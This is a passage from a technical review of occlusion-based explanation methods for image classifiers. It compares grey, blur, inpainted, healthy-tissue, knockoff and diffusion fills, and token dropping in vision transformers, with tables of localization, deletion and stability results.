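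The grey fill also creates a mismatch between LIME's linear model and the classifier's input. In the linear model, a grey superpixel has the value 0 and contributes nothing to the sum, but the classifier receives a grey shape with edges. LIME-G, the generative version, replaces that shape with inpainted pixels and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME and LIME-G with the software's default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 masked images.

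### A blur mask without penalties

The third method began as Fong and Vedaldi's learned blur mask, which Agarwal and Nguyen call MP. In preliminary experiments, adding an inpainter to its search did not make the heatmaps more accurate. Agarwal and Nguyen attributed this to the instability of the search and to the penalties on area and roughness, which limit how much the inpainted content can influence the mask. Chang and colleagues had also found this combination brittle.

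Agarwal and Nguyen therefore built MP2 without penalties, jitter or a fixed number of steps. It starts with the whole image visible. At each step it removes the two cells with the largest gradients in a 28×28 mask, and stops when the target-class probability falls to chance, 0.001 for ImageNet or 0.003 for Places365. They took the procedure for growing the mask from an attack that fools classifiers by changing a few pixels. MP2 fills the removed cells with blur, and MP2-G fills them with inpainted pixels.

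With blur, the search often cannot reach its stopping point. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred all 2,000 images, the classifier still gave the right class an average probability of 0.3198, and 0.929 for one image. For an image like that, MP2 keeps removing cells until the heatmap covers the whole picture. So in this pair the fill changes the length of the search as well as the content of the masked images. The pair is also less neutral than the other two, because Agarwal and Nguyen designed MP2 after the inpainter had failed to improve the original method.

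### A thousand missing birds

Before comparing heatmaps, Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well each fill removes an object. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined the bird in each with a segmentation network, and replaced it with one of four fills. A second classifier, Inception-v3, then labelled the results. They also measured how closely each altered image resembled the original, using MS-SSIM, which compares local structure at several scales, and LPIPS, which measures the distance between a trained network's internal features for the two images.

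| Fill over the bird | Still labelled correctly (%) | MS-SSIM (lower = less similar) | LPIPS (higher = less similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Blur | 26.4 | 0.941 | 2.423 |
| Grey | 13.3 | 0.731 | 3.186 |
| Inpainting | 8.9 | 0.707 | 3.208 |
| Noise | 4.4 | 0.692 | 3.639 |

Agarwal and Nguyen summarise this by saying that blurred and greyed birds remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. That is right for blur, but for grey the ratio is only 1.5. Grey pixels contain nothing of the bird, but the grey area keeps its outline, which is still a clue to the species. The inpainter paints over the outline too.

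Noise did better than inpainting on all three measures, so it is the better choice if the only goal is to destroy the evidence. The case for inpainting also depends on realism. A noise-filled image is unlike any photograph, and the classifier may fail on it partly because the noise disturbs its response to the untouched background. The test can't separate that disturbance from the loss of the bird. Using each fill to cover an equal area of background instead of the bird would have shown how much harm the fill does by itself.

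The 8.9% for inpainting is also well above chance, about 0.1%. The inpainting network may have filled some feathers back in, or Inception-v3 may recognise some species from their surroundings.

### Small gains from the fill

Agarwal and Nguyen then scored the heatmaps by localization error, the deletion metric and the saliency metric. Lower is better in every column. The baseline is a box around the whole image in the first column and a random heatmap in the others.

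| Method | Localization error (%) | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Saliency metric, ImageNet | Saliency metric, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.7 | 0.2083 | 0.2151 | 0.3294 | 1.1170 |
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9 | 0.1996 | 0.2560 | 0.3774 | 1.1311 |
| SP-G | 38.95 | 0.1769 | 0.1944 | 0.3122 | 1.1148 |
| LIME, grey | 28.05 | 0.1355 | 0.1919 | 0.1191 | 0.9597 |
| LIME-G | 26.55 | 0.1171 | 0.1582 | 0.1159 | 0.9568 |
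| MP, blur | 29.35 | 0.1654 | 0.2014 | 0.1182 | 1.0413 |
| MP2, blur | 24.4 | 0.1530 | 0.1980 | 0.0890 | 0.9331 |
| MP2-G | 24.03 | 0.1311 | 0.1871 | 0.0540 | 0.9156 |
| FIDO-CA | 27.9 | 0.1638 | 0.1987 | 0.1071 | 0.9263 |

Inpainting improves all three methods on every measure. The grey sliding patch produces worse boxes than simply boxing the whole image, and it scores worse than a random heatmap in three of the other four columns. Inpainting the patch (SP-G) lowers its localization error to 38.95%, barely better than the 39.7% for the whole-image box. The caption of the published table gives 38.56% for that box instead, and if that figure is correct, SP-G is also worse than the whole-image box.

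The choice of method matters far more here than the choice of fill. Replacing a grey sliding patch with grey superpixels lowers the localization error by almost 14 points, and switching from MP to MP2, both with blur, lowers it by 5. Inpainting lowers it by 3 points for the sliding patch, 1.5 for LIME and 0.37 for MP2, which is about seven images out of 2,000.

Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2-G outperformed every other algorithm on the deletion metric, but in their results LIME-G did better on both datasets, scoring 0.1171 against 0.1311 on ImageNet and 0.1582 against 0.1871 on Places365 (lower is better). The gains from inpainting on this metric are still some evidence in its favour. The test removes pixels by setting them to grey, so any advantage from matching the test's fill should have gone to the grey versions of the sliding patch and LIME, yet these did worse than the inpainting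 versions.

*Removing Input Features via a Generative Model to Explain Their Attributions* (Agarwal, Schonfeld and Nguyen, 2019), the first version of the paper, found no significant difference between the generative and ordinary versions of the methods in either deletion or insertion. It used a different sample, which excluded photographs with more than one object. The published paper reports an advantage for the generative versions in deletion and leaves insertion out. Since the sample and one of the methods changed between the two papers, it's hard to know which result is more typical, and I would not put much weight on the deletion gains alone.

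### Grey outside the object

Agarwal and Nguyen traced the sliding patch's poor boxes to how the classifier responds when the patch misses the object. They moved a 53×53 patch along one row of a photograph of a nail and recorded the probability of "nail". With grey, the probability started to fall while the patch was still far from the nail and approached zero as the patch covered it. With inpainting, it stayed nearly level until the patch reached the nail. The grey version therefore produced a large blob of importance around the nail, while the inpainted version marked the nail itself.

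They repeated the measurement on 1,000 ImageNet images. When the patch lay outside the labelled box, grey changed the probability by 0.09 on average and inpainting by 0.04. Some of the 0.09 may reflect the classifier's real use of the background, which an inpainter would hide by repainting the background correctly. But if a grey patch changes the probability by 0.09 almost anywhere, it is hard to draw a tight box around the object.

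### Jigsaw puzzles and paper towels

LIME greys out many regions at once, which affects the classifier more strongly. Agarwal and Nguyen collected the top labels for 100,000 of LIME's masked images, 500 from each of 200 photographs. About 20.5% of the labels were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a frilly grey-brown mushroom). An even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give those three 0.3%. The labels for LIME-G's images were spread almost evenly.

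Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 photographs because LIME-G had given much more stable heatmaps than LIME on them, and the other 100 because it had given less stable ones. The share for ordinary photographs could therefore be different. The pattern is still clear evidence that grey superpixels add something of their own, since they make a picture look like a puzzle whatever it showed before.

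This also spoils the linear fit. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, LIME's masked images got a probability near zero whichever superpixels were missing, and the classifier labelled four of the five examples "paper towel". If the outputs are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.003, the linear model fits almost nothing but noise. LIME-G's images, made from the same photograph with the same masks, often kept a high probability and lost it when the dog's eye was missing, so the fit could assign the importance to the eye.

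### Changing the random seed

A heatmap that depends heavily on arbitrary settings is of little use, so Agarwal and Nguyen changed one setting of each method and compared the resulting heatmaps for 1,000 images. They used five patch sizes from 5 to 53 pixels for the sliding patch, and mask grids of 28, 56 and 112 cells per side for MP2. For LIME they changed only the random seed, with 500 masked images per run. Structural similarity compares local patterns in two heatmaps, edge correlation compares the directions of their edges, and rank correlation compares the order in which they rank the pixels. A value of 1 means that the heatmaps agree completely. Each cell gives the result for the usual fill and then for inpainting:

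| Method | Structural similarity | Edge correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.698 → 0.781 | 0.604 → 0.691 | 0.404 → 0.317 |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | 0.553 → 0.647 | 0.848 → 0.896 | 0.573 → 0.667 |
| LIME, 150 superpixels | 0.163 → 0.371 | 0.708 → 0.776 | 0.155 → 0.379 |
| MP2 | 0.476 → 0.479 | 0.453 → 0.569 | 0.522 → 0.698 |

With 150 superpixels, two LIME runs that differ only in their seed have a rank correlation of 0.155, so they rank the superpixels very differently. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise. Inpainting raises the correlation to 0.379, which is still low. More masked images would also help, since 500 samples are few for estimating 150 weights.

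The exception is the sliding patch, whose rank correlation fell with inpainting, also on Places365, where it went from 0.452 to 0.332. Agarwal and Nguyen call the two versions equal on this measure because the results varied widely between images. A likely reason for the fall is that SP-G gives most of the image an importance close to zero, so the order of thousands of nearly equal values is mostly chance, even if the heatmaps look alike.

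Stability doesn't make a heatmap correct, either. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would score 1 in every column.

LIME-G's stability advantage over LIME was largest on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while LIME was more stable mostly on birds and medium-sized objects. Agarwal and colleagues connect this with what DeepFill can paint well, and suggest using inpainters that are given the image's class. In the examples where LIME-G did worse, its masked images all kept a high probability. The linear fit then fails for the same reason as in the kuvasz photograph, because outputs that are all near one leave as little variation to explain as outputs that are all near zero.

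### Deletion or preservation

Agarwal and Nguyen disagree with Chang and colleagues about whether to use an inpainter for preservation or deletion. FIDO-CA, from Chang and colleagues, preserves a small region, so the inpainter has to fill in the rest of the image. Agarwal and Nguyen's MP2-G deletes the object, so the inpainter only has to fill in that area.

The argument for deletion rests on how the inpainter was trained. DeepFill was trained to fill holes in photographs, where the surroundings show what belongs inside. Preservation requires it to generate the surroundings instead, such as the sky, branch and leaves when only a bird remains. Agarwal and Nguyen tried both tasks on 50 bird photographs. When DeepFill painted over the bird, the results looked realistic. When it painted the background, it put beaks and feathers into the scenery, because the bird was the only texture left to reuse.

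Chang and colleagues avoided deletion because the search can lower one class's probability by raising any of the 999 others, and they worried that this would produce strange masks. The bird photographs don't address that concern, since they show that preservation produces strange images.

MP2-G beats FIDO-CA on every measure, which Agarwal and Nguyen take as confirmation that deletion suits inpainters better. But MP2 with plain blur, which uses no inpainter, also beats FIDO-CA on localization, deletion and the ImageNet saliency metric. Much of the lead must therefore come from something else, such as how MP2 grows its mask or when it stops. Running FIDO with both objectives on the same images and measures would have been a much better test.

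The two groups also judge a fill by opposite results. Chang and colleagues removed scattered pixels and preferred fills that kept the probability high, while Agarwal and Nguyen removed whole birds and preferred a fill that lowered it. Each standard makes sense for the holes it was applied to, because a good inpainter should complete a bird that is still recognisable around scattered gaps, but has no bird to complete once the whole bird is removed. Choosing a standard is harder for holes between these extremes.

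### The restored freight car

The freight car from the beginning shows what happens with such a hole. These are the probabilities of "freight car", which is 0.832 for the original photograph:

| Region removed | Usual fill | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the car (sliding patch) | 0.391 | 0.840 |
| Pieces of the background (LIME) | 0.003 | 0.898 |
| The region chosen by MP2 or MP2-G | 0.001 | 0.001 |

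In the second row, inpainting corrects an obvious error, since the car is still there and the classifier recognises it once the grey pieces are gone. The opposite error appears in the first row. The patch covers part of the car, DeepFill completes the car from what is left, and the probability ends up slightly higher than before. The covered part's importance is 0.441 with grey and −0.008 with inpainting, so the generative heatmap shows a piece of the freight car as weak evidence against "freight car".

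This is the same drawback of conditional sampling, and it is noticeable when the patch is small. A 29×29 patch covers 1.7% of the image. If the object fills half the image, the patch hides about 3% of the object, and the inpainter can usually reconstruct the missing piece. SP-G then marks only the parts that the inpainter can't predict from the surroundings.

That may explain some of SP-G's weak localization. In the examples where its boxes were worse than the grey patch's, Agarwal and colleagues saw heatmaps concentrated on a distinctive feature of the object, while the human-drawn box surrounds all of it. This is less of a problem for methods that can remove the whole object at once. In the third row, MP2-G removes the whole car, and the probability falls to 0.001 in an image that still looks like a photograph.

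### Fifteen minutes for one heatmap

Agarwal and Nguyen report that DeepFill takes about 0.2 seconds per 512×512-pixel image on a graphics processor. At that speed, the 4,356 fills SP-G needs for one heatmap would take nearly 15 minutes. On an ordinary processor, at 1.5 seconds per fill, they would take about 1 hour and 50 minutes. The experiments used 256×256-pixel images, so the real times were probably shorter.

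The other two methods need fewer fills. LIME-G's 1,000 masked images take about 3 minutes and 20 seconds. MP2-G removes two of its 784 cells at a time, so with one fill per step it needs at most 392 fills, which take about 78 seconds. SP-G is by far the slowest of the three and has the worst localization error.

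## Healthy tissue and diffusion models as the fill

An inpainter replacing part of a freight car could reasonably fill the gap with sky, track or more of the car. The choice is clearer for a lesion in a medical scan, because without the lesion the patient would have healthy tissue there. *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images* (Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines deleting a lesion as replacing it with its healthy-looking equivalent.

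The simple fills can fail badly on scans. Uzunova's doctoral thesis, *Generative Deep Learning Models for the Automatic Analysis and Synthesis* (2021), gives the example of a brain lesion on a common type of MRI scan. Blacking out the lesion leaves a dark spot that still looks like a lesion, so the classifier may still label the scan as diseased. Blurring a large, uniform lesion changes it very little.

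### A generator trained only on healthy scans

Uzunova and colleagues generated their fill with a VAE, as FIDO did for one of its six fills. They trained the VAE only on healthy images so that it would reconstruct a lesion as healthy tissue, and used the reconstruction in the usual masking formula.

The method searches for the mask as Fong and Vedaldi did in 2017, with the same settings, so only the fill is new. Unlike an inpainter, which receives only the pixels outside the hole, the VAE receives the entire scan, so its fill can still depend on the lesion. Uzunova describes the generated images as rather blurry, so part of the effect may come from lost detail.

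For retinal cross-sections, Uzunova trained the VAE on 6,900 slices from 115 healthy scans. The diseased slices came from a different collection, with labels for three conditions. For the brain, she made 160 diseased MRI scans by copying four lesions, one at a time, into each of 40 healthy scans. She compared each heatmap with the lesion's outline using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pixel inside the lesion has a higher importance than a random pixel outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

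| Condition | Healthy tissue | Constant value | Blur and noise | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid inside the retina | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Fluid beneath the retina | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Detached pigment layer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Brain lesion | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The 2019 paper claims the best results of all five methods, but the results in the thesis are more mixed. Blur is ahead by 0.01 on two of the three retinal conditions and fails on the third, so the healthy fill's advantage there is mostly that it is more consistent. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, concludes that none of the methods gave satisfactory explanations, although the VAE did better than constant values and blur.

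On the brain scans, the healthy fill locates lesions far better than the other two fills. These figures exclude one of the four lesions, which no method located reliably even though the classifier separated healthy from diseased scans perfectly. The classifier may have recognised those scans by something other than the lesion.

Uzunova showed this danger with another classifier, which she trained on healthy retinas from one collection and diseased retinas from the other. It was 100% accurate, but nearly all the heatmaps highlighted the background, which was noisier in the healthy collection. Those heatmaps would have counted as failures if compared with lesion outlines, although they correctly showed what the classifier had learned.

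### Masses painted out of mammograms

Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, used an inpainter built from partial convolutions, which never receives the hidden pixels. At each position, a partial convolution computes a weighted sum of only the known pixels its filter covers and divides it by their number. Unlike an ordinary convolution, it therefore needs no placeholder value for the hidden pixels. If the filter covers at least one known pixel, the result counts as known in the next layer, so the hole shrinks from layer to layer.

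The classifier separated mammograms with masses from healthy ones. Its training set had 1,231 scans with masses and 2,000 healthy scans. The inpainter was trained only on the healthy scans, with up to 400 small holes in each image. The test set had 334 scans with masses and 778 without.

Major and colleagues ran a control that the experiment with the missing birds lacked, because they painted over healthy tissue as well as over masses. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, repeated it. The AUC now measures how well the classifier separates the two kinds of scan:

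| Alteration | Major and colleagues | Lenis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Healthy tissue painted over | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Masses painted over | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Painting over healthy tissue hardly affects the classifier, which is good evidence that the fill itself does little harm. But an AUC of 0.83 is surprisingly high for a mass detector after the masses have been painted over. The random holes may have covered only part of each mass. Tumours also push the surrounding tissue aside, as Uzunova points out, and a healthy fill inside the tumour's outline leaves that distortion in place. The classifier may also partly recognise the source of the scans, since those with masses came from a curated version of the database and the healthy ones from the original.

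To make a heatmap, Major and colleagues searched for a small, smooth mask that makes the scan look healthy to the classifier. (Their printed formula does this only if its class c is "healthy", although the text calls c the pathological class.) The centres of the highlighted regions were on average 137 pixels from the centres of the labelled masses, compared with 144 to 200 pixels for CAM, depending on the threshold, and 163 to 166 for a gradient map. When they removed the penalties on the mask's size and roughness, their method's average distance rose to 163 pixels, so the penalties account for much of the result.

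They did not test grey or blur because they considered such fills unsuitable for medical images. The report therefore lacks a comparison using the same search with a different fill, which would show the value of healthy tissue. Lenis and colleagues show blur next to inpainting in a figure but give no numbers for it.

Lenis and colleagues replaced the search with a network that predicts the mask in one pass. It produces 75 mammogram heatmaps per second, while the search takes 27 seconds for one. Boxes drawn around its highlighted regions matched 45% of the labelled masses, compared with at most 30% for the gradient map and 28% for Grad-CAM. The researchers used an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.125, much more lenient than the usual 0.5, because they expected the classifier to focus on the edges of masses.

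They also tested chest X-rays of patients with tuberculosis, using an inpainter trained on healthy X-rays from a private collection of 1,700 images. Painting over healthy tissue lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.88. Nobody had outlined the diseased areas in these images, so they could not test the effect of painting over the disease.

If the tissue around a hole suggests a tumour, an accurate conditional sample should often contain one, while a generator trained on healthy scans should almost never produce one. With a healthy fill, the heatmap therefore shows how the classifier's output would change if the region were healthy, rather than if its contents were unknown. This is probably more useful to a doctor, but Uzunova acknowledges that her method can't explain why a classifier calls a scan healthy.

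### Knockoffs

Most photographs have no equivalent of healthy tissue. Popescu and colleagues used FIDO with knockoffs, replacement pixels that fit the data but differ from the originals as much as possible. Knockoffs rely instead on two statistical conditions. Swapping any set of pixels for their knockoffs must leave the distribution of the data unchanged, so a partly replaced image is as typical as a real one. The knockoffs must also carry no information about the label beyond what the original image contains, which is guaranteed if the method makes them without using the label.

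The first condition also means that knockoffs can't help with the two pixels that are always identical in real photographs. After we swap pixel 1 for its knockoff, the pair must still match, so the knockoff has to equal pixel 2 and therefore the original pixel 1. The fill restores the original image, and pixel 1 again gets no importance.

The 2021 experiment meets the conditions only approximately. In theory, each new knockoff depends on all the other original pixels and on the knockoffs made so far. Popescu and colleagues overwrote the pixels one after another in the same image, so the VAE no longer received the original values of the pixels already replaced.

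They compared the fills on 2,966 correctly classified handwritten digits. These are the saliency metrics for the preservation objective, where lower is better, at three thresholds for the highlighted region:

| Threshold | Background colour | VAE inpainting | Knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.266 | −0.440 | −0.418 |
| 0.5 | −0.228 | −0.334 | −0.391 |
| 0.6 | −0.154 | −0.167 | −0.363 |

Knockoffs had the best average and depended least on the threshold, but they were consistently ahead only for the digits 0, 3 and 8. VAE inpainting did slightly better for most other digits. Popescu and colleagues suggest that knockoffs did well on 0, 3 and 8 because the knockoff of one of these digits often looks like another of the three. If the knockoff of an 8 is a 3, the two differ mainly in the strokes on the left, which distinguish the classes. When the knockoff was a typical example of the same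 digit, the heatmap could not show which strokes to change.

### How a diffusion model fills a hole

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Mangussi, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, describe its training, which begins by mixing an image x with random noise ε:

noisy image = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps. At a = 0.25, a pixel with the value 0.8 becomes 0.4 + 0.87·ε. The network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

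RePaint, an inpainting method from 2022, uses such a network without retraining it. Wang, Liu and Geng (2025), in *GuidPaint*, explain how it joins the new content to the old. In outline, the process is:

1. Fill the whole image with random noise.
2. Let the network remove a little of the noise everywhere.
3. Overwrite the pixels outside the hole with the original ones, adding as much noise as the rest of the image still has.
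4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The two parts may not fit together at first, so RePaint repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it again.

Different starting noise leads to a different fill. For occlusion, this makes it possible to draw K plausible fills for the same region and calculate both an average importance and a spread:

A = s(x) − [s(x'₁) + … + s(x'_K)]/K

spread = standard deviation of s(x'₁), …, s(x'_K)

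Suppose the original probability is 0.9. Five fills for one region give probabilities of 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.60, and five for another give 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Both regions have an average importance of 0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.014 for the first and 0.37 for the second. All five fills for the first region lower the probability by about the same amount. Only the last two fills for the second region lower it, so it would be worth checking what they contain.

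Prediction difference analysis also averages over several fills, but its Gaussian model can produce little more than smooth colour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the need for a model of the missing pixels as a drawback of that approach. A trained diffusion model can fill this role and also generate textures and objects.

The spread also depends on the inpainting method, so switching methods could change it even for the same classifier and photograph. In *IS-Diff*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2025) filled the same holes twice and used LPIPS to measure how much the two results differed. The difference was 0.227 for an existing method and 0.307 for their own, which starts from random colours resembling the rest of the picture instead of plain noise.

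### Hours for one heatmap

Occlusion heatmaps made with diffusion fills still seem to be rare. Mangussi and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of diffusion inpainting in medicine and did not list explaining classifiers among the main uses, which they gave as removing artifacts, creating training data, reconstructing healthy tissue and detecting anomalies.

The closest use is in testing heatmaps made by other methods. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, paint over the most important parts of an image with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They say their test takes 10 iterations, compared with at least 300 for making a heatmap entirely by inpainting. *IBO* (2024) also proposes using inpainting to evaluate explanations, for microscope images of tissue.

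The inpainters in the main comparisons by Lyu and colleagues took between 3 and 22 seconds per image on a recent graphics card. At those speeds, the methods from earlier experiments would take:

| Method | Fills | At 3 seconds | At 22 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP2-G, at most | 392 | 20 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| LIME-G | 1,000 | 50 minutes | 6.1 hours |
| FIDO | 1,200 | 1 hour | 7.3 hours |
| Sliding patch, one fill per position | 4,356 | 3.6 hours | 26.6 hours |
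| Sliding patch, ten fills per position | 43,560 | 36 hours | 11 days |

FIDO took about a minute with its GAN. Wang and colleagues report 138 to 381 seconds per image, on an older graphics card and mostly with more steps. Averaging over ten fills is therefore practical only for a few large regions, such as the objects in a photograph.

Some models save time by removing noise from a compressed version of the image, but this can cause problems with fine masks. Cohen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels poorly, so they use patches of 16×16 pixels. The model would probably handle FIDO's scattered single-pixel holes poorly too.

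### Nearly empty images and invented anatomy

Lyu and colleagues tested how well the inpainters fill larger holes in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured quality with FID, which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when the two sets are more alike.

| Inpainter | Wide irregular holes | Half the image missing | All but the centre missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePaint | 25.0 | 43.0 | 143.0 |
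| FLUX.1 Fill | 29.8 | 38.2 | 108.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill with IS-Diff | 28.3 | 36.4 | 93.7 |

All three inpainters do much worse in the last column, where only 64×64 of the 256×256 pixels remain, about 6% of the image. This supports Agarwal and Nguyen's preference for deletion, because a preservation mask may leave a region that small. Lyu and colleagues also report that earlier methods sometimes fail by filling a hole with a single colour, which creates the same problem as a grey square.

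In medical images, a realistic fill can still be wrong. When Uzunova used a CycleGAN, an older kind of generator, to translate brain scans from healthy to diseased and back, small invented lesions appeared in the scans that should have been healthy again. If a fill contained such a lesion, it could raise the classifier's probability of disease, and the heatmap would then show the replaced healthy tissue as evidence against disease.

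That example doesn't show how often diffusion models make the same mistake. Mangussi and colleagues conclude that these models generally produce plausible anatomy, but also criticise the lack of standard benchmarks, limited variety of data and narrow validation. Even when the generated anatomy is plausible, it may differ from the patient's own.

### Telling the inpainter what to paint

Agarwal and colleagues suggested giving the inpainter the image's class to get more realistic fills. GuidPaint similarly uses a classifier's gradients to steer the fill towards a chosen label, such as "goldfinch" or "goldfish". If the user doesn't know the label, a classifier can predict it from the image.

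Guiding the inpainter with a class label would bias the occlusion result, because the label gives the inpainter information about what the covered region contained. In the dog-and-cat example, the dog's head had an importance of 0.549. An inpainter guided by "dog" might paint another dog's head and restore the original dog score, which would give an importance of zero. One guided by "cat" might paint a cat's head and raise the cat score from 2.5 to 4.5. The dog's probability would then fall to 0.047, giving an importance of 0.771, even though the classifier relies on the original head as much as before.

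The bias would be worse if the guiding classifier were the one under study. Its gradients could steer the fill toward patterns that change the classifier's output without depicting the class, as with the masks that added swirls to a cup.

Cohen and colleagues prompt Stable Diffusion with the name of the classifier's second choice. A heatmap passes their test only if the new prediction is that class, so changes to unrelated labels such as "jigsaw puzzle" don't count. They remove at most half of the image, because with larger holes Stable Diffusion often gets the second class by adding another object. They also had to restrict the test to classes that Stable Diffusion can paint recognisably, which excludes some of ImageNet's finer distinctions.

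## Classifiers that tolerate missing patches

The methods so far keep the classifier fixed and look for a better fill. The alternative is to use a classifier that tolerates missing patches, so that a plain fill does little harm or the researcher needs no fill. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compares an ordinary convolutional network with a vision transformer that leaves the removed patches out of its input. The paper uses "missingness bias" to mean the distortion of a classifier's output caused by the fill rather than by the loss of the covered content.

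### Grey edges

A convolutional network processes grey pixels like any others. Suppose a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 slides along a row of sky of brightness 200, interrupted by a grey patch of brightness 128. The filter gives 0 in the sky and inside the patch, but −72 at the patch's left edge and 72 at its right edge. Later layers combine these responses with those from real edges, so the effect spreads into the uncovered part of the image. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) shows such edge artifacts around a masked square after the first block of layers in ResNet-50.

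Removing many small patches creates far more edge than removing one large patch of the same area. On a 14×14 grid of 16-pixel patches, removing a random half leaves about 183 borders between a kept patch and a removed one, or roughly 2,900 pixels of edge. Removing the left half of the image leaves only 224 pixels of edge.

### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer turns each of those 196 patches into a token, which includes a code for the patch's position. Attention then combines information across tokens. For each token, the network scores all the tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average. None of this requires exactly 196 tokens, so Jain and colleagues remove a patch by deleting its token and leaving the other tokens' position codes unchanged.

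For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 1 get weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Without the third token, the softmax gives the other two 0.73 and 0.27, and no grey value enters the average. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) gets the same effect by setting the removed token's score to a large negative number before the softmax. Setting that token's weight to zero after the softmax gives a different result, because the remaining weights then add up to only 0.79.

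*LibraGrad* (2024) gives two more reasons to delete tokens. Black paint barely changes a patch that is already black, and a transformer may use a patch's token as working space for calculations unrelated to the patch's content. However, deleting the token also removes that working space, so the output may fall even if the patch's content was irrelevant. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) reports that the token-sampling version of RISE gets better insertion, deletion and pointing results than earlier methods.

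### A flatworm becomes a crossword puzzle

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, which has 26 million weights, with the transformer ViT-S, which has 22 million, on 10,000 ImageNet images. They blacked out 16×16 patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the matching tokens for ViT-S. They removed the patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using a saliency map from ResNet-50 for both networks.

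Removing a random half of the patches shifted ResNet-50's labels from a nearly even spread over the classes towards a few, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was missing, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. It labelled a partly hidden flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug".

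ResNet-50's labels also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so losing evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. Jain and colleagues found similar results with superpixels, with other convolutional networks, and with average or random colours as the fill. Blur caused less bias but left some objects recognisable. Very large patches also caused less bias, which is consistent with the edge calculation.

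The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removing patches. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. Dropping tokens worked better, but ViT-S with blacked-out patches still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so much of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) had already found that transformers were far more accurate than convolutional networks on images with many patches set to zero.

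### LIME with eight colours

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. They used 1,000 masked images per heatmap and compared the top patches for all 28 pairs of colours using Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two, a similarity of about 0.05.

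For ResNet-50, heatmaps made with different colours agreed little more than random ones did. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, because 1,000 masked images are few for estimating 196 weights. Repeating LIME with the same colour would show how much. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the heatmaps always agree perfectly because a missing token has no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

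Jain and colleagues provide better evidence with a second test, in which they removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the label stayed the same. They compared four sources of heatmaps: the network itself, a copy trained from a different random seed, the other type of network, and random heatmaps. For ResNet-50, the label changed at about the same rate with all four. For ViT-S, it changed fastest with the network's own heatmaps, followed by the copy's, while the other two had little effect.

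Masks learned with Fong and Vedaldi's method and a black fill also did no better than random on ResNet-50. Dropping tokens can't fix this method directly, because its search needs mask values between 0 and 1, but a token is either present or absent.

### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi adapted convolutional networks to missing pixels without retraining them. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask through the network along with the image. At each convolutional layer, it takes three steps:

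1. Extend the kept region outwards by filling each neighbouring position with the average of the known values next to it, until the border is as wide as the filter.
2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Keep an output if its filter covered at least one kept value, and erase it otherwise.

The final averaging layer counts only the kept positions. In the row of sky, the border would have a brightness of 200 instead of 128, so the filter would output 0 at the edge.

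These are the areas under ResNet-50's accuracy curve as it loses 16×16 patches, where higher is better:

| Removal | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When removed patches are filled with black or grey, removing patches at random does more damage to the classifier's predictions than removing the most important ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the crossword pattern that scattered patches form. With layer masking, removing the most important patches first does more damage, as expected.

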